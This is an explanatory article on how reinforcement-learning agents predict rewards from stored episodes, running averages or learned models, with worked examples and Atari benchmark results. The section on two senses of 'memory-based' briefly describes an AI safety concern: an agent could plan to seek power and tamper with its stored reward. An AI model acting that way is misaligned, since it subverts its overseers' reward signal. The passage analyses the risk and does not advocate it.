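# Memory-based and model-based prediction of rewards in reinforcement learning

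## What is the difference between remembering rewards and modelling them?

In reinforcement learning, a learner acts, receives a number (the reward) that reflects how good the result was, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Psychologists and neuroscientists use the term for animals and people, and computer scientists use it for programs. In all these cases the learner has to predict rewards from past experience, because it can only prefer one action to another if it expects that action to bring more reward. It can look up what happened on earlier occasions, or it can work out how actions lead from one situation to another and which situations are rewarded, and calculate the prediction from that. The two methods can disagree even when they start from the same experience.

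### Situation, action, reward

At each step the learner observes its situation, called a state, takes an action, receives a reward and enters a new state. For a mouse in a maze, the state is the junction where it stands, the action is a turn to the left or right, and the reward is the number of food pellets it finds at that step, usually zero. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats this loop as a Markov decision process, in which the current state contains everything about the past that matters for what comes next. The environment is described by a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state after a given action in a given state, and a reward function, which gives the expected reward for that action in that state. The learner typically starts without knowing either function.

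A single reward is a poor guide to action, since a turn that pays nothing may lead to the arm with the food. Learners therefore aim at the return, which is the sum of rewards from some moment on, with later rewards usually discounted:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps contributes 0.86 to the return, and the same reward after 17 steps contributes 0.84, so the mouse does slightly better by reaching it sooner. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. The return at any moment equals the reward at that moment plus γ times the return from the next moment, and many learning methods use this relation to work one step at a time.

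A policy is the rule by which the learner chooses actions, such as "always turn left" or "toss a coin at every junction". The value of a state is the return the learner can expect from it under a given policy. The value of an action in a state is the expected return if the learner takes that action first and follows the policy afterwards. Suppose a left turn at some junction leads immediately to four pellets and a right turn to none. The junction has a value of 4 for a mouse that always turns left and 2 for a mouse that tosses a coin, even though the maze is the same. A value is therefore a prediction about both the environment and the learner's own later behaviour, and it can be wrong about either.

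### Three ways to hold experience

Memory-based prediction uses stored records of experience, each containing the situation, the learner's action and the reward or return that followed. When the learner faces a choice, it searches for records of the same or a similar situation and only then computes an estimate from their outcomes. Ramani (2019), in *A Short Survey on Memory Based Reinforcement Learning*, reviews programs that use such a store and gives a reason for adding one. A neural network's weights change too slowly to preserve individual experiences, which makes it hard to compare the present situation with a rare one that led to a high reward. A store of records preserves that experience in full after one visit, but it grows with every step unless something prunes it, and it needs a measure of similarity between situations. Episodic control, which chooses actions by looking up the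 returns that followed similar past situations, has several versions that differ in how they limit the store's growth and measure similarity.

A running average needs far less room. The learner keeps one number for each state or action and moves it a little towards every new outcome:

V ← V + η(G − V)

Here η is a step size between 0 and 1. If the estimate is 0.5, the outcome is 1 and η is 0.1, the estimate moves to 0.55. The learner then discards the outcome. Many different histories could have produced 0.55, so the learner can't tell from the estimate which one occurred. Choosing an action takes little computation, because the learner only has to compare a few numbers. Many programs update their estimates before the full return is known. In temporal-difference learning, the update replaces G with the immediate reward plus γ times the learner's current estimate for the next state.

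Lengyel and Dayan, in *Hippocampal Contributions to Control*, describe such estimates as cached, meaning that they store the result of a long search that the learner no longer has to carry out. They add that learning one estimate from another, known as bootstrapping, uses experience inefficiently. Averages suit options that the learner meets repeatedly. When a decision rests on only one or a few past episodes, averaging is not enough and the learner needs a memory of the episodes themselves, as Iyer (2025) argues for human choices in *One shot reinforcement learning decisions engage hippocampus*.

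A learner that builds a model estimates the transition function and the reward function. In a small problem, counting will do: how often each next state followed each action, and what reward came with it on average. To predict, the learner looks ahead. It takes an action in imagination, lists the states that might follow and their probabilities, considers the best action in each of those, and works back to a single figure for the action it started with. In symbols, with R for the expected reward and p for the transition probabilities,

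Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′)

where the sum runs over possible next states s′ and the maximum over the actions a′ available there. The great attraction is that one new fact can correct many predictions. If the mouse finds a corridor blocked, every value that depended on the corridor changes at the next calculation, although no reward has changed. A running average would have to wait for disappointing outcomes to arrive and pull it down.

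Looking ahead takes a lot of computation, however. In Lengyel and Dayan's test problems, the learner has four actions in each state, and any of them may lead to one of three next states. Two moves ahead there are nine possible end points, and twelve moves ahead, which they also tried, there are 531,441. A person, or a program with limited computing time, has to ignore some of these branches, which causes errors in the prediction even when the model is good. Some programs do the computation before they have to act, by working out a policy from the model.

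A model made of counts does not distinguish one occasion from another. If the mouse found food on the one day when a lamp was lit, a sufficiently full record would include the lamp, but the counts would not if the description of the state leaves out lamps. Counts can always be recomputed from full records, but the records cannot be recovered from the counts, so the border between a store and a model depends partly on how much each record keeps.

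### Two doors

A small example shows how the three learners differ in what they store. A learner stands in a corridor with two doors. Door B always gives a reward of 0.5, and the learner has already learned this. Door A gives no reward itself but leads to a room with a lever. Pushing the lever gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise. Pulling it always gives 0. After one push or pull, the trial ends and the learner starts again in the corridor. There is no discounting, so the return from choosing door A equals the reward from the lever.

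The learner has been through door A ten times. On five visits it pulled the lever and received a reward of 0. On the other five it pushed the lever, and four of those pushes gave a reward of 1. Now it has to choose a door again.

| Form of storage | What the learner holds about door A | What it has lost | What it does at the moment of choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate records | Ten entries: "A, pull, 0" five times, "A, push, 1" four times, "A, push, 0" once | Only details that the entries never included | Finds the entries for A and combines their outcomes |
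| Running average | One number | The separate outcomes, and the lever action that came before each | Compares the number with 0.5 |
| Learned model | A led to the room in 10 cases of 10; a push paid 1 in 4 of 5; a pull paid 1 in 0 of 5 | Which visit was which, and their order | Looks through the door to both lever actions and works back |

None of the learners has access to the true probability of 0.8. The model's estimate of four in five happens to equal it, but five pushes would produce exactly four payments only about 41 per cent of the time, and five payments about 33 per cent of the time. With so little experience, a model can be wrong as easily as a list of records.

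Half of the outcomes that followed door A came after a pull. The model separates the two lever actions by design. Full records also separate them, but the learner still has to use the distinction when it combines entries. Many stores hold less than this. *Two-Memory Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a table in which each entry belongs to a state and an action and contains a return that followed. There, the entry for "corridor, door A" would contain a payment but not the lever action, which would appear only in a separate entry for the room. A learner with running averages might also keep numbers for "push" and "pull" to consult once it is inside, but its number for door A would still be a single figure, not broken down by lever action.

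### What "model-free" covers

Learning methods are usually classified into two branches, rather than the three rows in the table above. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes the split between model-free and model-based methods as the first fundamental distinction in reinforcement learning. It then divides the model-free branch into methods that estimate values and derive a policy from them, and methods that adjust the policy directly. The distinction between model-free and model-based methods is at least as old as the 1996 survey *Reinforcement Learning*, which defines a model-free method as one that learns a controller, meaning a way of choosing actions, without learning a model.

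By that definition, a list of ten visits and a single averaged number are both model-free, since neither requires the learner to estimate how actions change the situation. The split between value methods and policy methods does not separate them either. The 2024 overview *Reinforcement Learning* sorts eight popular methods by what each one learns, and lists value functions, policies and a transition model, but not a store of separate outcomes. That omission is reasonable in a summary of popular methods, but a reader who knows only the division between model-free and model-based methods will tend to picture a running average when they see the word "model-free".

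Whether a learner stores its experiences separately is a different question from whether it has a model of what leads to what. *Model-Free Episodic Control* (2016) presents an "episodic model-free system", which relies on stored returns, and distinguishes it from a "habitual model-free system", which relies on averages. The title includes "model-free" to distinguish the method from planning with remembered episodes. *Model-Based Episodic Memory Induces Dynamic Hybrid Controls* (2021) combines memory and planning in this way. Its memory stores whole trajectories, or sequences of events, each with a value, and a planning procedure consults them when making a decision. The system also contains a habitual component.

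If a model-based program outperforms a model-free one, the model may be the reason, or the model-free program may have lost useful information by averaging. In the second case, a program without a model that kept good records might have done as well. Lengyel and Dayan avoid this ambiguity by treating model-based, cached and episodic control as three separate systems, each with its own demands on experience and computation.

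A program can also store its experiences without making memory-based predictions. The Deep Q-Network, which learned to play Atari games, saves its experiences in a replay memory. As Ramani explains, it samples them at random to train a neural network, which then produces the estimates. The program does not consult the stored experiences when it chooses an action. In the terms used above, its prediction is a running average, because individual outcomes affect it only through the slow adjustment of the network's weights.

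### Two senses of "memory-based"

So far "memory" has meant the learner's own records of the rewards of past choices. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) use it to mean the physical memory of a computer. Their agent chooses among world-models, which are hypotheses that assign probabilities to observations and rewards for every sequence of actions. A human operator types in each reward and the computer stores it. One world-model might predict the number that the operator enters, while another predicts the number that the computer's memory will contain a year later. If nobody tampers with the memory, the two predictions are identical. The second is an example of a memory-based world-model, which means that its predicted reward matches the reward given as long as the agent follows its own policy, but depends on outside events that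 the agent's actions can affect. The distinction matters to AI safety because an agent that planned with such a model would have a reason to seek power in the outside world and alter the stored number.

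## How does a learner turn stored outcomes into a prediction?

All ten visits in the two-door example began in the same corridor, so the learner could find its records of door A by looking for an exact match. Exact matches are rare in most problems. In the three-dimensional mazes used in *Model-Free Episodic Control*, fewer than one lookup in a thousand found a stored situation identical to the current one. The learner therefore usually has to predict from similar situations, and its prediction depends on how it measures similarity.

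### From a picture to an action

A program that plays a video game might receive the screen as a grey picture of 84 by 84 pixels, or 7,056 numbers. It first encodes the picture as a shorter list of numbers, called a key. Short keys take up less storage and are quicker to compare. A good encoding also leaves out details that are irrelevant to the return.

The program then searches its store for the keys closest to the new one. It keeps separate records for each action, so it bases its estimate for moving left only on times when it moved left. Closeness usually means the straight-line distance between two keys. Comparing every key would take too long with hundreds of thousands of records, so the program arranges the keys in a search tree, which finds near neighbours quickly but occasionally misses one.

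The program assigns each neighbour a weight and combines the neighbours' returns into one estimate per action. It takes the action with the highest estimate, except on a small share of moves, when it picks a random action to discover alternatives.

Writing the new record takes longer, because the program knows the key and the action immediately but doesn't yet know the return. The simplest solution is to wait until the episode (one play of the game) ends, then work backwards. Each step's return depends on the next one's, so a single pass from the last step to the first completes every record. When the store is full, a new record replaces an old one, typically the one unused for the longest time. This keeps the store relevant to the places the learner visits now, but it may delete the record of a rare success that the learner has not come near since.

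### Weighting by similarity

The usual way to combine the neighbours is an average in which closer records count for more:

Q̂(s, a) = Σ wᵢGᵢ, with wᵢ = k(h, hᵢ) / Σ k(h, hⱼ)

Here h is the key of the present situation, hᵢ is the key of record i, and Gᵢ is the return in that record. The function k, called a kernel, is large when two keys are close together and small when they are far apart. Dividing by the sum over all the neighbours makes the weights add up to 1.

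*Neural Episodic Control* (Pritzel, Uria and colleagues, 2017) used the kernel 1/(d² + 0.001), where d is the distance between two keys. Suppose the store holds three records of the action "left", at distances 1, 2 and 3 from the present situation.

| Distance | Return | Kernel | Weight | Weight × return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 | 0.7345 | 7.345 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.250 | 0.1838 | 0.735 |
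| 3 | 1 | 0.111 | 0.0817 | 0.082 |

The estimate is 8.16, whereas a plain average of the three returns would be 5. The program makes the same calculation for each of its other actions and compares the results.

The choice of kernel matters most when no stored record is very close. If all three distances were four times as large, the weights would barely change and the estimate would still be 8.16. A Gaussian kernel, exp(−d²/2), falls off so steeply that at those distances the nearest record would receive almost all the weight, and the estimate would be 10. Pritzel and colleagues chose their kernel to avoid relying on a single record, and found that this made the program less sensitive to its exact settings. When all the neighbours are extremely close, the constant 0.001 dominates and the formula becomes a plain average.

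With any of these kernels, the estimate lies between the lowest and highest returns among the neighbours. A learner that has never received more than 10 from moving left therefore can't predict 12 for that move, even if its returns have clearly been rising as it nears a goal.

### When similar situations pay differently

The average is useful only if similar situations have similar returns. That depends as much on how situations are encoded as on the environment, and distances between raw images can be a very poor guide to which situations have similar returns.

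Suppose a junction in a maze has a small lamp on the wall. Turning left leads to a reward of 1 if the lamp is dark and −1 if it is lit. Each pixel has a brightness between 0 and 1, and the lamp covers nine pixels. The learner now faces a dark lamp and has two records of turning left. In the first, the lamp was also dark and the return was 1, but the learner stood slightly to one side, so 400 pixels along the edges of the walls differ by 0.3 each and the squared distance is 36. In the second, the learner stood exactly where it stands now, but the lamp was lit and the return was −1. Only the nine lamp pixels differ, by 1 each, so the squared distance is 9.

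The misleading record gets four times the weight of the useful one, so the estimate is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6, even though the turn would yield a reward of 1.

Real games have the same problem. *Model-Free Episodic Control* notes that the scrolling background in River Raid changes many pixels but is often irrelevant to the return. Lighting and wall textures do the same in three-dimensional mazes. A learner can deal with this by collecting records until some are very close to every situation it meets, or by finding an encoding in which the lamp counts for more than the walls.

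### Kernel-based reinforcement learning

The records so far contain returns. A learner can also store single transitions, each with a starting state, an action, the immediate reward and the state that followed, and compute the returns afterwards. Ormoneit and Sen (2002), in *Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning*, developed a method of this kind for problems in which states vary continuously, such as positions and speeds. Barreto, Precup and Pineau (2014), in *Practical Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write its estimate as

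Q̂(s, a) = Σ κ(s, sᵢ) [rᵢ + γV̂(s′ᵢ)]

The sum runs over the stored transitions for action a. Transition i started in state sᵢ, gave reward rᵢ and ended in state s′ᵢ. The normalised similarity weight κ has the same role as w in the earlier formula. The new term is V̂(s′ᵢ), the estimated value of s′ᵢ, which is the highest Q̂ of any action available there.

The learner has probably never started from exactly that end state, so it has no transition to continue with. Ormoneit and Sen's method treats each end state as a blend of the stored starting states near it, which links the stored transitions into a finite network. The learner can then calculate the value of every end state by setting all the values to zero and applying the formula repeatedly until they stop changing.

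A small example shows how a learner links stored transitions. The learner moves along a line, and its only action is a step to the right. It has stored three transitions: from 0 to 0.5 with no reward, from 0.4 to the end of the line with a reward of 10, and from 0.6 to the end with a reward of 6. The kernel gives no weight to transitions that start more than 0.2 away, and γ is 0.9. The point 0.5 is halfway between 0.4 and 0.6, so its value is the average of 10 and 6, or 8. The value of stepping right from 0 is then 0 + 0.9 × 8 = 7.2. The learner can calculate this even if it has never travelled from 0 to the end in one go.

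Because the calculation joins experiences in this way, *Deep Episodic Value Iteration for Model-based Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2017) calls the method model-based, even though it works directly from stored transitions.

Ormoneit and Sen proved two guarantees that neural-network value estimates generally lack. The calculation always converges to the same solution, whatever values it starts from, and the resulting policy approaches the best possible one as data accumulate. Barreto and colleagues explain that the second guarantee requires the number of transitions for every action to grow without limit while the kernel narrows at a suitable rate. With a finite store, the estimates are biased, and Ormoneit and Sen found that this bias is typically larger than in ordinary curve fitting.

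Barreto and colleagues think the method has not been widely used because it requires too much computation. Every stored transition adds a state to the network, and each round of the calculation compares all end states with all starting states, so doubling the data quadruples the work. Their version routes the transitions through a fixed number of artificial states. One matrix describes how the original states lead to the artificial ones, and another describes how the artificial ones lead back. Multiplying the two in the opposite order gives a small network of only artificial states, and the work then grows only in proportion to the data. They used this version to balance poles, schedule HIV drugs and control a simulated helicopter. The memory used by its incremental form does not depend on the number of transitions, so it does not keep them all as separate records.

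### Model-free episodic control

*Model-Free Episodic Control* uses a much simpler calculation and does not link transitions at all. For each action, the program keeps a table of situations with one return for each. At the end of an episode it goes back through the steps and updates the table:

Q(s, a) ← G if the table has no entry for s and a, and otherwise the larger of Q(s, a) and G

The entry for a situation is the highest return that has followed it. After returns of 3 and 7, the entry is 7, and a later return of 5 leaves it unchanged. Keeping the highest return lets the program repeat its best result immediately, but it exaggerates the value of actions whose outcomes depend on chance.

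When the program meets a situation that is already in the table, it uses only the stored number. For a new situation, it averages the numbers stored in the k nearest entries, without weighting them by distance. The three records in the example above would give an estimate of 5.

Blundell, Uria and their co-workers at Google DeepMind tried two encodings. One multiplies the picture by a fixed table of random numbers, which reduces it to 64 numbers. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, such a projection approximately preserves the distances between pictures, so any flaws in those distances remain. The other uses a variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress pictures and reconstruct them. The researchers trained it on a million frames of random play before the program began to learn.

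The first tests of the program used five Atari games: Ms. Pac-Man, Q\*bert, River Raid, Frostbite and Space Invaders. An hour of play is about 200,000 frames. The table held up to a million entries per action, k was 11, and the program made one move in 200 at random. The comparison programs were the Deep Q-Network (DQN), DQN with prioritised replay, which trains more often on experiences it predicted badly, and A3C, which trains a policy directly.

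The episodic program outperformed all the others early in learning in all five games. Some of the network-based programs later overtook it on Q\*bert and River Raid. The researchers' explanation was that episodes grew longer and each brought relatively little new experience, while the networks could generalise more widely from what they had.

These games suited the method unusually well because they contain no randomness of their own and each episode began in one of only thirty positions. About 60 per cent of the situation-action pairs in Q\*bert exactly matched a stored one, as did 50 per cent in Ms. Pac-Man, 45 per cent in Space Invaders and 10 per cent in each of the other two. Much of the early lead in Q\*bert may therefore come from repeating past successes exactly, with little need to judge similarity. The DQN results also came from a single run, while those for the episodic program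 came from five.

The mazes were a harder test of similarity, because the starting position varied and exact matches almost disappeared. The researchers compared the program only with A3C there:

- In the easiest maze, where the task was to collect apples worth 1 each, the episodic program learned quickly, but A3C eventually collected apples more efficiently.
- With lemons worth −1 added, the episodic program needed fewer than 3 million frames to reach a level that took A3C more than 40 million steps.
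- In a maze with an apple at one of its four ends and lemons at the others, coloured cues showed the way at each junction. The episodic program took between 20 and 30 million frames to learn a policy with a positive expected reward, and A3C never did.

In the mazes, the autoencoder did better than the random projection, and the number of neighbours had a large effect on the final score. In most of the Atari games, neither the choice between the two nor the number of neighbours made much difference. This is what one would expect if the program was generalising between similar situations in the mazes and mostly repeating what it had done before in the games. The autoencoder did noticeably worse than the random projection on Frostbite, possibly because random play does not get far in that game and so gave it poor pictures to learn from.

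### Neural episodic control

Neither of those encodings takes reward into account. An autoencoder learns to reconstruct the whole picture, so it may preserve the displayed score as accurately as the position of an enemy. Neural episodic control, Pritzel and colleagues' method, instead trains the encoding on returns.

A neural network converts the picture into a key. For each action, the program finds the 50 nearest keys in a store of up to 500,000 and computes the similarity-weighted average given earlier. It then compares these estimates with the returns that followed and adjusts the network to reduce the error. If two pictures have nearby keys but very different returns, the average will be wrong for at least one of them, and the adjustment tends to move the keys apart. In the lamp example, training would gradually make the nine lamp pixels have more effect on the key. Training also adjusts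 the stored keys and values. Because the network changes slowly, older keys remain roughly comparable with new ones.

The program doesn't wait for the end of the episode before it writes a record. It adds up the next 100 rewards and estimates the rest from its own store:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ⁹⁹r₉₉ + γ¹⁰⁰ max Q̂(s₁₀₀, a′)

The program repeats each action for four frames, so 100 steps take less than seven seconds of play. With γ = 0.99, the factor γ¹⁰⁰ is about 0.37, so the looked-up part still has considerable influence, and the stored number combines observation with prediction.

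If the same key comes up again, the program updates the stored value as a running average instead of keeping the highest return. Pritzel and colleagues found that the step size could be high, so an entry adjusts within a few visits. When the store is full, the program overwrites the entry that has gone longest without appearing among the neighbours in a search.

They tested the method on 57 Atari games, after choosing its remaining settings on six of them. The scores below are medians across the games, scaled so that random play scores 0 per cent and a human player scores 100 per cent.

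| Frames of play | Neural episodic control | Model-free episodic control | DQN with prioritised replay | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 16.7% | 12.8% | −2.4% | −0.7% |
| 4 million | 36.0% | 26.6% | 2.7% | 2.4% |
| 10 million | 54.6% | 45.4% | 22.4% | 15.7% |
| 20 million | 72.0% | 55.9% | 38.6% | 26.8% |
| 40 million | 83.3% | 61.9% | 89.0% | 52.7% |

A million frames is between four and five hours of play, and 40 million is about 185 hours. Both episodic methods had learned something useful in the first few hours, when the DQN programs were still playing no better than chance. Measured by mean score, the episodic methods lost their lead sooner. At 20 million frames, neural episodic control had a mean of 121.5 per cent, against 165.2 per cent for DQN with prioritised replay. At 40 million frames, neural episodic control had a mean of 144.8 per cent, and only model-free episodic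 control scored lower. A few games with very high scores can dominate a mean, but finishing in the last two places is still a poor result for the episodic methods.

Several things besides the memory could explain the fast start. One is that neural episodic control passes reward back over 100 steps at once, while DQN does so one step at a time. Pritzel and colleagues also tested Q\*(λ) and Retrace(λ), two programs that pass reward back faster than DQN. After 2 million frames, these programs had medians of only 0.1 and 0.2 per cent, compared with 27.8 per cent for neural episodic control, so faster propagation of reward alone evidently wasn't enough to produce the fast start.

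A second difference is that the DQN programs and A3C clip every reward to the range from −1 to 1 to keep training stable, and the episodic methods don't need to. In Ms. Pac-Man, clipping makes the reward for eating a dot the same as the reward for eating an enemy, and Pritzel and colleagues observed that only the episodic program actively pursued the larger rewards. But neural episodic control also learned much faster in Pong and Boxing, where no reward falls outside that range, so the memory probably accounts for a good part of the advantage. Pritzel and colleagues only speculate that the advantage comes from the combination of the store, the 100-step returns and the learned encoding.

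The learned encoding helped on average but not in every game. In Pong, where the return depends on a ball a few pixels wide, neural episodic control scored 20.4, while model-free episodic control, which uses a random projection, scored −20.0, close to the worst possible result. In Q\*bert, the game with the most exact matches in the earlier experiments, model-free episodic control scored 12,500 and neural episodic control scored 7,419.

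### Later results on limited data

Even the fast start looks slow by current standards. Researchers now usually measure learning from little data on Atari 100K, a benchmark of 26 games. A program may take 100,000 actions in each game, each lasting four frames, for a total of 400,000 frames, or 111 minutes of play. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021) introduced EfficientZero, the first program to exceed human performance in both mean and median score within that limit. Its mean was 190 per cent of human performance and its median was 116 per cent. EfficientZero learns a model of the game and searches through possible sequences of actions before each move.

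Its successor, *EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), reached a mean of 243 per cent and a median of 129 per cent. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) still named it as the state of the art on the benchmark.

Neural episodic control had a median of 17 per cent after a million frames, two and a half times as much data. The comparison isn't exact, because the benchmark uses fewer than half of the 57 games and leaves out those that require advanced exploration. But the choice of games is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

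A program can outperform episodic control without a model. *Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023) presented BBF, a model-free program with a large neural network. Wang and colleagues list its mean score as 225 per cent and its median as 92 per cent. BBF keeps its experiences in a replay memory, as DQN does, but makes eight updates for every action, whereas DQN makes one for every four. Schwarzer and colleagues periodically reset part of the network to stop it from fitting too closely to so little data.

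In *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026) improved on BBF by averaging the estimates of five such networks. With two updates per action, the mean of the middle half of all scores was 96 per cent for their program and 84 per cent for BBF. The improvement took about eight times as much computation.

Looking up neighbours still has an advantage in speed. In *Fast and Data Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Pixels via Non-Parametric Value Approximation*, Long, Blair and van Hoof (2022) returned to a fixed encoding and a nearest-neighbour search, and reported competitive scores on Atari 100K with a program that ran more than 100 times faster.

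Other researchers keep the store but give it a smaller role. The program in *Two-Memory Reinforcement Learning* chooses before each episode whether to act from its episodic table or from a neural network, and the probability of using the table falls as training goes on. Both parts learn from all the experience, so the network benefits from successes first achieved using the table. Liang, Zhang and Liu (2024), in *Episodic Reinforcement Learning with Expanded State-reward Space*, describe a common arrangement in which the network chooses every action and the retrieved returns are used only to train it. Training penalises the network for departing from its usual target and from the average return of similar past situations. In their own version, the retrieved returns become part of the reward, and the network also receives the retrieved states as input.

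EfficientZero V2 relies less on the rewards recorded in old experience, because they reflect the policy that the program followed at the time, which may be much worse than its present one. For older experiences, Wang and colleagues therefore train the program on a value calculated with its current model and policy instead of the recorded sum of rewards.

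## How do actions taken in between change what a stored outcome predicts?

The ten records of door A have an average return of 0.4, and door B always returns 0.5, so a learner that compares averages chooses B. But five of the ten returns from A came after the learner pushed the lever, and those five average 0.8. A learner that intends to push the lever next time should choose A, which would return an average of 0.3 more per trial than B.

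The figure of 0.4 is accurate if the learner keeps acting as it did, because it pushed on half its visits and half of 0.8 is 0.4. A stored return depends on both the choice and the policy that followed it. Once the learner finds out that pulling is useless and improves its policy, the old returns become misleading, even though nothing behind the door has changed.

Model-free episodic control keeps the highest return, so it gives door A a value of 1. This leads the learner to the better door here, because the highest return came after a push. But the value is too high, since no policy can get more than 0.8 from door A on average. If door B gave a reward of 0.9, the learner would still choose A and get 0.1 less per trial on average. Using the average return after a push, 0.8, as door A's value leads to the better door in both cases.

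### Storing and reweighting the later actions

The simplest fix is to store the lever action in the record for door A and average only the records whose later actions match what the learner now intends to do. This works well for one lever, but with ten levers in a row there are 1,024 sequences of pushes and pulls, and the learner will have no record of most of them.

A second repair, importance sampling, keeps all the records but gives each a weight. The weight is the probability that the new policy would take the recorded later actions, divided by the probability that the old policy would take them:

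V̂ = (1/n) Σ wᵢGᵢ, with wᵢ = Π π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s)

The product runs over the later actions in record i. Suppose the old policy pushed or pulled the lever with equal probability and the new one always pushes. A push then has a weight of 1/0.5 = 2 and a pull has a weight of 0/0.5 = 0. Four pushes each had a return of 1, so the weighted returns add up to 8, and dividing by the ten records gives 0.8.

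The answer comes out neatly because exactly half the visits were pushes. If the coin had produced seven pushes, six of them rewarded, the estimate would be 12/10 = 1.2, which is more than the lever's maximum reward. A common variant divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records. It would give 12/14, or 0.86, and always stays within the range of the recorded returns, but it is somewhat biased in small samples. Both versions require the probability that the old policy would take each action, and neither can help a learner that has only ever pulled.

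Weighting is difficult over long sequences. After ten levers, a record in which the learner pushed every time has a weight of 1,024 and every other record has a weight of 0, so only about one episode in 1,024 contributes to the estimate. *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2017) proves that, even when the learner divides by the sum of the weights, in the worst case the number of episodes it needs to cut its squared error by a constant factor grows exponentially with the number of steps.

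Weighting each reward only by the actions that came before it often reduces the variance of the estimate, but not always, even though later actions can't have affected that reward. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (2019) gives a two-step example in which the old policy chooses actions A and B with equal probability, and the new policy chooses A with probability 0.6. The first step always gives a reward of 1, and the second gives a reward of 1 only if B is chosen at that step. Weighting whole episodes gives an estimate with a variance of 0.12, while weighting each reward separately gives 0.24. Choosing B at the second step raises the return but lowers the episode's weight, so the two effects partly cancel, and separate weighting loses some of that cancellation.

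*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) avoids the long product by comparing how often each policy visits each state. Suppose the ten levers are in ten rooms, each lever gives any reward immediately, and the learner moves on to the next room whichever way it moves the lever. Both policies then visit the tenth room equally often, so a reward there needs only a weight of 2 for the push that produced it, regardless of the nine earlier levers. In most problems the two policies visit states at different rates, and the learner has to estimate the ratio of those rates from its records, which is hard when it doesn't know the transition function.

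### Joining pieces of different episodes

Reweighting gives no weight to the five visits on which the learner pulled the lever, but the learner still saw on those visits that door A leads to the room. It can use that information by splitting each visit in two. The first piece runs from the corridor to the room and is the same in all ten visits. The second runs from the room to the reward and has an average return of 0.8 for a push and 0 for a pull. Joining the first piece to the better of the two continuations gives door A a value of 0.8. The learner could also use pushes it made after entering the room some other way.

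Researchers call this trajectory stitching, and a learner can do it without keeping separate records. Temporal-difference learning stitches one step at a time if it updates the value of door A towards the value of the best action in the room. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a step into a valuable state can then pass that value backwards even if the rest of the episode went badly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* contrasts this with the Decision Transformer, a network that learns to reproduce recorded sequences of actions given the return they led to. The network may fail to produce a combination of good actions that no single recorded episode contains in full.

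In small problems, different episodes often pass through exactly the same state, so value estimates from one can inform the other. In large problems, episodes almost never share a state. *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues, 2025) compares an ant on a sheet of paper, which keeps crossing its own path, with a fly in an empty room, which rarely does. The paper examines whether temporal-difference learning still has an advantage in large problems over Monte Carlo learning, which trains a network on complete returns and, on the usual view, cannot stitch together parts of different episodes.

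Their programs moved boxes around a grid. In one task, some boxes were always already in place during training, but the test required the program to move all of them. The Monte Carlo programs often handled this change about as well as the temporal-difference ones. Temporal-difference learning had a slight advantage overall, but network size made a much bigger difference. A network that gives similar values to similar states can connect two episodes that share no state, so the ability to combine episodes seems to depend largely on how well the network generalises.

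In the other, harder task, training only required moving boxes between adjacent quarters of the grid, while the test required moving them to the opposite quarter. Performance fell rapidly as the number of boxes increased, and even temporal-difference learning could fail. Halfway through a diagonal move, the boxes may be in three different quarters at once, an arrangement that never came up in training.

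Joining also assumes that the pieces meet in the same state. Suppose the lever works only if the learner picked up a key in the corridor, and the room looks the same with or without the key. Joining an arrival without the key to a push that produced a reward would then lead the learner to predict a reward it cannot get.

### Carrying credit across a long delay

*Optimizing agent behavior over long time scales by transporting value* (Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019) describes experiments with keys and doors of this kind. The tasks have three phases. In the first, the agent can do something useful but gets no immediate reward for it. It then spends 30 seconds collecting apples, which give rewards unrelated to the first phase. In the last phase, it can earn a reward that depends on what it did in the first.

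At 15 frames per second, the apple phase lasts 450 steps. With a discount factor of 0.96, a reward 450 steps away shrinks to about a hundred-millionth of its size, so it has practically no influence on what the agent learns to do in the first phase. A discount factor of 0.998 preserves about 41 per cent of the reward, but the return then also includes most of the reward from the apples. The number of apples varies between episodes, which makes it hard to tell whether a high return came from the agent's actions in the first phase or from the apples it collected later.

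The researchers' algorithm, Temporal Value Transport, uses the agent's memory to skip the apples. The agent stores a compressed description of every moment. When it later predicts reward, it searches the store and gives each moment an attention weight. A strong search suggests that the moments it retrieves have something to do with the reward ahead. If the agent at time t₃ recalls time t₁, the algorithm adds the value predicted at t₃ to the return from which the agent learns at t₁:

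R(t₁) = r(t₁) + γV̂(t₁ + 1) + αV̂(t₃)

The factor α discounts the transported value once for the whole jump, not once for every step in between. If the search retrieves several moments, each receives a share in proportion to its attention weight. The algorithm leaves out very recent moments.

In the main experiment, the agent could look for a coloured square in a two-room maze during the first phase, and in the last phase it had to pick the matching colour from four squares on a wall. Each apple was worth five points, and the total from apples had a variance of 630, so it typically varied by about 25 points. Without Temporal Value Transport, the agent wandered the maze at random. At a discount factor of 0.96, it did slightly better than chance in the last phase because it sometimes came across the square by accident. Two simpler agents also failed to learn to look for the square. With Temporal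 Value Transport, the agent learned to search for the square reliably, and it learned faster than the agent without the algorithm did in a version where the apples were worth nothing.

In the key task, the agent doesn't need memory to act well in the last phase, since it should always go to the door. It still recalled the key when it predicted reward in front of the door, and this was enough for it to learn to pick up the key. The other agents did not learn this reliably, although simple ones did when the apple rewards varied little. Much of the difficulty therefore came from variation in the apple rewards, not just from the delay.

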